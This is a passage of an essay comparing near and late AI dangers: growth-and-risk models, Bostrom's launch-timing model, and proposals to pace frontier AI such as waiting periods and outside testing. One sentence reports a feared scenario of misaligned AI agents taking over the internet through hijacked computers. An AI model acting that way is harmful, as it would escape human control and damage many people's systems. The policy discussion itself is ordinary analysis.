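Later people will probably be richer, too, and so more willing to pay for safety. Aschenbrenner built an economic model on this idea in 2020 and later developed it with the economist Philip Trammell. In their model, we may be living in a "time of perils", with technology that could destroy us but not enough wealth to make us spend much on protection. In that case, faster growth raises the risk at first but lowers it in the long run.

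Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) argue in *Existential Risk and Growth* that faster technological growth can lower total existential risk, because humanity spends less time at each level of technology, including the dangerous ones, and sooner becomes rich enough to choose safety.

The first reason works even without the second. Suppose that humanity will spend 50 years at today's level of technology, with a hazard of 0.1% a year, then 100 years at a perilous level, with 0.5% a year, and will then be safe for good. Doubling the speed of progress halves both periods. (The numbers are invented.)

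| Speed of progress | Catastrophe within 50 years | Within 100 years | Ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 5% | 26% | 42% |
| Doubled | 14% | 24% | 24% |

Faster progress almost halves the ultimate probability of catastrophe, but a government that looked only at the next 50 years would conclude that faster progress nearly triples the risk.

This result depends on the hazard being a state risk, which builds up over time. For a step risk, such as the danger of each new invention, going faster only brings the same risk sooner. A passage from the paper quoted in 2PML's *Strategy* (2026) makes this point and adds that faster growth increases the risk if the hazard rises faster than the pace of experiments. For example, if doubling the pace quadruples the hazard but halves how long it lasts, a total risk of 10% becomes 19%.

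A commenter on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a forum post about the model, raised a similar objection. The commenter expected the hazard to fall almost to zero if growth stopped for a thousand years, since nobody would be inventing anything dangerous. That depends on whether the technologies we already have are safe. The abstract of the 2025 version, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025), concludes that if any risky technology already exists, the growth rate that minimizes risk is typically above zero.

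The model also supports acceleration only if a safe future is reachable. Aschenbrenner notes that catastrophe may be unavoidable if the danger grows quickly with the size of the economy and research brings rapidly diminishing returns. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also make an exception for extreme policy failures. Their 2024 result is about acceleration that favors no sector, so it doesn't support speeding up AI while safety research continues at its old pace.

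### When waiting costs lives

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) asks when to launch a superintelligent AI if only people alive today count. Bostrom compares the launch to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, and a successful superintelligence might cure aging and most diseases.

In the simplest version, people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and 1,400 years with it, which is how long they would live if they kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. If launching it has a probability x of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when

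(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97%, but that threshold depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%.

People can also choose to delay the launch. Waiting gives researchers time to reduce the risk, but people die in the meantime. Bostrom's model assumes a constant death rate of one in forty a year, which matches an average of 40 years left but is more than three times today's actual rate. Waiting another year is worthwhile only if the safety gained outweighs those deaths. Starting from a 50% risk, the best delay is about nine years if safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, about four years if it halves the risk each year, and zero if it removes only 1% a year. These delays are calculated from Bostrom's assumptions, not taken from the paper's tables.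 Very fast safety progress favors launching early because the work is soon done, and very slow progress does too because waiting hardly reduces the risk.

Bostrom also expects safety research to speed up once people have the finished system to study. In many of the paper's scenarios, the best plan is therefore to develop the system quickly, then pause for months or a few years before full deployment. Discounting future years at 3% makes the best launch date later, because the extra centuries of life are worth less. If life after the launch is also much better, discounting can instead make the best date earlier. Giving priority to the old, sick and poor also makes it earlier.

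The choice to count only existing people matters most. If all generations counted equally and humanity could last a million years, a ten-year delay would lose only 0.001% of the future. The delay would then be worthwhile for almost any reduction in risk, unless something else was likely to wipe out humanity in the meantime. Bostrom leaves this view for future work and says the models alone don't imply a policy. The mathematician Häggström nonetheless reads the paper as an argument for rushing ahead and calls that position abhorrent.

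The long lifespans Bostrom considers would also change the comparison between Tara and Uwe. If people alive today could expect to live 1,400 more years, about half of them would still be alive in 3026. Tara's expected loss per person would then be 1.3 times Uwe's instead of 22 times. So the self-interested case for ignoring late dangers depends on AI not extending our lives very much.

### Near and late dangers in the pacing proposals

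On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace automated AI development (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) define pacing as controlling when AIs above a given level of capability are developed. By this definition, pacing directly changes only when powerful AI arrives.

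Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the letter asks for preparation, not a slowdown now. It says that society may need "the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece, 2026). Someone who expects no danger before 2101 could sign that. Countries may need many years to agree on how to check each other's AI development, and a late danger leaves time for such slow preparation.

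In his September essay, Amodei worried about a much nearer danger, that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned AI agents could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers. He thought that even an extra year or two spent on safety could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) rejects a general pause and proposes a law with five elements: risk assessments, outside testing, independent evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing of the frontier. Lifland (2026) quotes the details in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. For the first 60 to 90 days, the speed limit would stop a company from using a much more capable model to improve future models, and a government agency could extend that period. The government could also block training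 or releases that pose an unacceptable risk.

Anthropic adopted a wait of only 14 days and delayed training its next model from November to January, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

These measures would cause delays of much less than a year. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The delays are short because researchers would keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Lifland similarly estimates that the 60-to-90-day wait for AI that can do nearly all white-collar work would cause a delay of 3.5 to 5 months. But both estimates come from the AI Futures Project's model, so they aren't independent. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown,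 and wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible while governments negotiate.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares frontier AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In Häggström's view, Amodei proposes slowing to 85 when the driver should stop. The comparison assumes that the edge is close. If it were a thousand kilometers away, stopping now would achieve little, but the driver would still need working brakes to stop later.

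Even a short delay could be worthwhile by Bostrom's reasoning. If superintelligence would end all deaths immediately, about 21 million people, or 0.26% of humanity, would die during a 126-day delay. The delay would therefore save lives overall if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than about a quarter of a percentage point. Someone who expects no danger this century would doubt that a delay could lower the chance that much.

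| Proposal | Assumes a near danger? | Case for someone who expects no danger before 2101 |
|---|---|---|
| International tools for pacing AI | No | They may take decades to build, and later governments could use them |
| Risk assessments, testing and evaluators inside companies | No | They cost little and would show whether the danger is closer than expected |
| Government power to block unsafe models | Only if the government uses it soon | The power would be there when people needed it |
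| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days | Yes | Weak, apart from practice for later |
| Pause in AI research as soon as possible | Yes | Very weak, since the costs start now and researchers might learn more by waiting |

Few real skeptics are this relaxed about the current century. The median skeptic in the 2023 study gave a 7.6% chance of a bad outcome from AI before 2100. Many of the proposals would also help against AI-assisted cyberattacks, which are already happening.

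Rosenberg and colleagues quote a skeptic who wanted the same policy response whether the chance of 60% of humanity dying was 1% or 25%. The skeptic was right about cheap policies. With 8.3 billion people alive, a measure that removed a tenth of the risk would save an expected 5 million lives if the chance was 1% and 125 million if it was 25%. Accident reports and outside tests are worth their cost in either case.

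If superintelligence would otherwise end all deaths, however, a year's pause could result in up to 62 million deaths, which is too many if the risk of catastrophe is 1% but acceptable if it is 25%. In Growiec and Prettner's model, a planner acting for all of humanity would pay a great deal to reduce even a small risk of extinction, and might prefer never to build transformative AI if the risk couldn't be brought to zero. That result assumes that wealth can improve people's lives only up to a limit. Without that limit, the gains from AI could outweigh the risk of extinction.

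A premature pause could also hurt those who expect the danger late. Bostrom warns that if people pause too early and conclude that the pause was pointless, they may refuse to pause again when it would help. The adjustable waiting period in Amodei's plan reduces this problem. Tara would want the agency to lengthen the period almost immediately, while Uwe could support the same law and expect the agency to keep the period short for decades.
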